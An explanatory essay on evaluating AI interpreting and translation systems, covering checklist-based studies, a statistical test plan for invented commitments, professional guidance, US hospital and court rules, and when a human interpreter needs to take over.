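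BLEU, an older score, counts the words that a translation shares with a reference translation. COMET, a newer one, uses a model trained on people's ratings to predict how good a translation is. Neither accounts for who is speaking to whom. In a mock trial at the University of Surrey, one speaker said, "Thank you. You may read it," and a machine interpreter said in Romanian, "Thank you. Maybe you read it." This scored 92 out of 100 on COMET even though it turned permission into a guess (Braun and Singureanu, *AI, technology and the spoken word*, 2026). In another sentence, which also contained legal mistakes, the software addressed the judge with the informal Romanian "you".

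A literal translation of the American employee's email would pass a test of translation accuracy, because it keeps the name she used, "Kenji". The version that calls him Section Chief Sato and moves her apology to the beginning would probably score lower, although it suits him better.

### A checklist instead of one score

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, from September 2026, replaces the single score with a checklist. The researchers had ten systems translate 5,624 short scenes from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, covering all 12 directions between those languages. For each scene, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 16 yes-or-no criteria in three layers. The first covers meaning, such as names and quantities, the second covers purpose and tone, such as whether a request still works as a request, and the third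 covers manners, including honorifics and face. A simulated listener replied to each translation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then decided which criteria the translation met. The study defines success as the share of criteria met, which does not require a real listener to have understood the translation.

All ten systems did best on meaning, worse on purpose and worst on manners. In one scene, Google Translate's Korean translation of an Indonesian sentence about being unable to change the past scored in the top quarter for accuracy, but it met only 2 of 23 criteria because it sounded cold where the speaker was being warm. The comparison is a little unfair to Google Translate and the two other dedicated translation systems, because they received only the text while the language models also received a description of the scene.

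Accuracy scores were also poor at ranking good systems' work. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro renderings that scored in the top quarter for accuracy, 10% to 12% met no more than 60% of the criteria, while 62% to 70% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90% of the criteria.

The researchers then tried four prompts on about 1,090 difficult scenes. The table shows the average share of criteria that seven systems met, with a column for each target language.

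| Prompt | All | Arabic | Bengali | Indonesian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a translation | 36.4% | 24.4% | 46.9% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| The same, with a description of the scene | 40.3% | 28.6% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 35.8% |
| Instructions to analyse purpose and tone | 49.0% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| The same, with notes on both languages and cultures | 51.3% | 33.9% | 59.8% | 60.2% | 52.4% |

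Most of the improvement came from having the system think about purpose and tone. The cultural notes added only 2.3 points, and the test may have inflated that gain because the model that wrote the checklists had the same notes.

The percentages are useful for comparing prompts, but they don't measure how often conversations fail. Two of the systems scored about 16 points higher in six-turn conversations than in single turns, and a follow-up test showed that most of the difference came from how the model had written the checklists. Native speakers agreed with the model's verdicts 75% of the time, and least often on manners. In three of the four languages, the model was stricter than the native speakers, by up to 18.8 points. The speakers knew only the language of the rendering and never saw the original, so their verdicts weren't an ideal standard either.

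For an intermediary, the bigger problem is that every criterion has the same weight. A rendering that meets 15 out of 16 criteria scores 94%, whether it missed an honorific or the amount of a refund. A checklist that a model writes from the original may also have no criterion for catching an admission that nobody made, such as the Japanese email's "my failure to check properly".

### A test plan

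A fairer test can keep the checklist for tone but has to treat facts and commitments separately.

1. Write at least 100 scenarios in which norms clash, such as a soft refusal, a courtesy offer or an apology that admits nothing. Add controls in which the same words mean exactly what they say. Without controls, a system that doubted every yes would look clever. For each scenario, list every fact, request, promise and admission on either side.

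2. Run each scenario twice, with the languages and roles swapped. A Korean-speaking buyer complains to an English-speaking seller, and then an English-speaking buyer makes the same complaint to a Korean-speaking seller. Without the swap, an evaluator can't separate the effect of being Korean-speaking from that of being the buyer. Language can matter a great deal, as when copies of one model struck more deals in Korean than in English. Run some scenarios with professional interpreters too, because a gap that remains with them probably comes from the speakers.

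3. Have a bilingual checker compare the renderings with the list. If a promise, fact or admission has appeared, vanished or changed, the conversation fails, however courteous it was. The World Health Organization used a similar rule when it tested machine interpreting on recordings from its 2024 assembly. According to Braun and Singureanu, a single error that could damage its reputation was enough to rule a rendering out.

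4. Recruit several raters from each culture. Those from the sender's culture read the original, and those from the receiver's culture read only the rendering. Both groups answer the same questions: What does she want? Has she promised anything? Is she annoyed? The answers should match, even where the wording differs. This way only the third step needs bilingual people, whom the communicative success researchers could not find for all their language pairs.

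5. Report the results for each side. In the Surrey trial, when speakers paused for the interpreter, the machine made 8.9 weighted errors per 100 words from English into Romanian and 12.4 from Romanian into English. An average of 10.6 would hide the fact that the Romanian speaker's own words suffered more than the court's. The same goes for outcomes, such as a refund of €60 for English-speaking buyers and €48 for Korean-speaking ones.

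6. Include conversations in which the intermediary ought to stop and call a person. Count the times it failed to, and the times it called one needlessly.

The designer has to repeat the test after any change to the model or its instructions. In the table above, changing the prompt alone moved the Korean score by 20 points.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the checker finds no invented commitments in 100 independent conversations. The true rate could still be about 3 in 100. If the intermediary invents a commitment in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% bound:

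p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A service that handles 10,000 conversations a month could therefore pass this test and still invent nearly 300 commitments a month. The highest rate the test can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations tested, if none contains an invented commitment. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without an invented commitment.

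The 100 conversations need to be independent. If they are ten stories repeated with different names, and each story always passes or always fails, the test has only ten cases and the limit is 26%. The two swapped versions of a scenario aren't independent either, so the plan needs 100 scenarios rather than 50.

The formula also assumes that the checker misses nothing. Models can do the first pass cheaply, but in the communicative success study, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 81% of the planted errors. With that detection rate, 100 clean conversations would put the limit at 3.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6% when the researchers reworded criteria so that the right answer flipped. An evaluator should plant some false promises to find out how many the checker catches.

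If the intermediary invents a commitment in one of 100 test conversations, the upper limit on its rate of such errors rises to about 4.7%. The designer can fix the fault, but rerunning the same 100 conversations proves little, because the system was corrected using those cases.

### What professional bodies ask for

Testing an intermediary on a few hundred conversations cannot make it safe enough for every setting, so professional bodies have tried to define where it may be used at all. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, founded in 2023 by people in the interpreting industry, published guidance in June 2024. As Spulak summarises it in *Machine Translation* (2025), people should be able to refuse the AI and get a human in good time, switch to a human at any point, and report errors easily.

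The order of decisions appears in the SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024). If the conversation isn't low-risk, use a human. If it is low-risk and simple, use AI. If it is low-risk but complex, use AI under human oversight, provided that the AI can cope, and otherwise a human. (The accompanying diagram calls for oversight in the simple case too.)

When a person must take over depends on what counts as low risk. In August 2025 the SAFE AI Task Force and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET) released the first part of a toolkit for organisations that buy AI interpreting systems. It has five checklists and a scale from "no risk" to "high risk", but according to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, it leaves each organisation to define low and high risk. Its model contract terms require a pilot and a human backup, according to MultiLingual's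 *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release “AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit”*. The second part was to cover performance measures and the third the law, but there was no sign of either by early December 2026.

CoSET was due to present a risk framework at a summit in April 2026. MultiLingual's announcement, *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*, describes the existing checklists and a "Deaf-Safe" principle that technology should widen access without causing dangerous misunderstandings. It doesn't define the line between low and high risk either.

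### Rules for hospitals and courts

The clearest binding rule covers American healthcare. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (current to 20 July 2026) requires the health providers it covers to offer a qualified interpreter free of charge, though patients may decline. If providers use machine translation for a text that is critical, technical or non-literal, or where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review it. That clause is about written translation, so checking a transcript of a conversation afterwards would not replace the duty to offer an interpreter for speech.

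Officials have been less clear about timing. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* recounts that in May 2024 the US health department declined to require human review of every machine translation. A letter it sent that December called for review of critical documents "as soon as practicable", in the words of McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. Under the letter, interpreters should also keep the tone and emotional level of the original, so a system that makes patients sound more deferential would fall short even if it conveyed every fact correctly. In June 2026 the department said it would not enforce some parts of the 2024 rule, but those parts concern sex discrimination, not language, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains.

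American courts have mostly advice to work from. Spulak, writing for the National Center for State Courts, advises courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom. Outside the courtroom, they may use it for brief, simple exchanges, such as directions to the toilets, if the person agrees. But a question about where to find a courtroom can turn into one about a missed hearing, and staff need training to notice when that happens.

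A Wisconsin bill to allow AI translation in court proceedings failed on 23 March 2026 (Wisconsin Legislature, *Senate Bill 295*, 2025). Its sponsors had cited costs and a shortage of interpreters, while critics told Wisconsin Public Radio that mistakes could be costly and open rulings to appeal. Ireland's Courts Service, however, is considering AI to reduce the roughly €4 million it spends each year on translation and interpreting (Murphy, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, 2026).

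### When a person has to take over

These documents leave the line between low and high risk to whoever deploys the system. Four criteria can help to draw it.

| Criterion | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | A hearing could end in a tenant's eviction | A human interpreter works from the start |
| Irreversible effects | A patient is about to consent to surgery | A human interpreter goes over the decision before anyone acts on it |
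| Someone will rely on a rendering they can't check | A clerk gives a driver a deadline for producing a licence | A bilingual person confirms the deadline before the driver leaves |
| Conflicting instructions | A clinic promises that everything will go across, but tells the system to leave out prices | The system stops and tells both parties, and a named person at the clinic settles the matter |

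Any of the first three can also apply to mediation and bargaining. The domestic worker whose employer keeps her passport needs a person who knows the law and can act on it, and a delegate shouldn't sign a ten-year lease on its own.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply, because people who need an interpreter can almost never check the rendering. If that alone required a human interpreter, AI could almost never be used. The criterion should apply only when someone will act on the words and won't discover a mistake in time. The World Health Organization's testers made a similar distinction. Machine renderings in their test averaged 46% against a pass mark of 75%, and they recommended machine interpreting only for internal use, among staff who know the languages being spoken. Newer systems may score much better, but a listener who knows both languages remains a good safeguard.

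From about 2020, at least 32 California courts used a translation app at counters and help desks. Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) quotes from the app's records an exchange in which a Spanish speaker asked for the final document in a drink-driving ("DUI") case to use in immigration proceedings. The app mistook "DUI" for "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for a contraceptive coil, and the clerk read that the visitor had an IUD. After some confusion, the clerk replied that the court had no cases for this person.

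Alarms for such moments work better if they don't depend on the translation being right. A second request to repeat something, an answer that doesn't fit the question, or any date, sum or signature can prompt the clerk to call an interpreter. A list of alarm words such as "DUI" or "immigration" would have failed here, because the app lost "DUI" and translated the usual Spanish phrase for immigration papers as "paperwork".

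The interpreter who takes over also needs the record. They should compare what each party originally said with the machine's rendering, tell both parties about any mistake, and ask each of them what they think they have agreed. Until the interpreter has done this, nothing the parties settled through the machine should bind them.

### When no interpreter comes

Human interpreters are often unavailable, so an obvious objection to these criteria is that they compare AI with an interpreter who doesn't exist. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) cites a study in which about a quarter of hospitals in areas of high need offered no language help.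 Speakers of less common languages find it especially hard to get an interpreter.

The alternative to an AI is often a relative rather than a professional interpreter, and several California courts tell people to bring one. A relative may know the person's dialect and notice confusion that software would miss. But a daughter who wants her father's prognosis kept from him would be a poor interpreter, and a woman seeking protection from her husband may not be able to speak freely through his brother. An AI has no ties to the family, and it leaves a record. If no professional is available for such a conversation, a well-tested AI is probably better than the relative. Except in emergencies, American health rules bar children from interpreting and allow an adult companion to interpret only if the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present.

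It is not obvious that AI is better than no interpreter. Only 8% of respondents to a SAFE-AI survey in late 2023 agreed that it was, but many of them provide interpreting for a living, so this is weak evidence of what patients want. A stronger reason for doubt is that two people with no interpreter know they haven't understood each other, while a fluent but wrong translation can, as Language Access Advocates point out, leave both believing they have.

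AI may also perform worst in the languages with the fewest interpreters. Spulak cites a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions in which Google Translate was 94% accurate in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but a hospital can't assume that a good result in Spanish will hold for a language with far less training data.

Sometimes an interpreter is "unavailable" only because nobody called one. California court staff often fail to use the telephone interpreters they already have, according to Language Access Advocates. In one Los Angeles eviction case, the judge refused to wait for an interpreter, who arrived after the hearing. Cheap AI would make it easier to stop waiting for interpreters and to stop hiring them. Lopez Vera fears that hospitals would come to tolerate a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak English, and accepts AI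 only as a supervised supplement when no professional interpreter is available.

The shortage of interpreters justifies using AI only for what can't wait. Suppose a man arrives at a hospital at 3 a.m. with a tight chest. Lopez Vera warns that software might translate his description of pressure as "discomfort", and a doctor might then send him home. The doctor should still use the AI at once, but ask him to point to the place and choose between pressing, burning and stabbing, and treat the pain as serious until someone has ruled that out. Meanwhile, a nurse should phone for an interpreter. If he needs an operation that can safely wait until morning, the doctor can wait for the interpreter before seeking his consent.

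The health rule's emergency exception is a model for this. It lets an untrained adult interpret while the hospital looks for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or supplement what the two sides said. The exception doesn't mention AI, but the same condition would suit AI well. The hospital should also log the language and the length of the wait each time it uses AI because no interpreter came, so that it knows which interpreters to hire.
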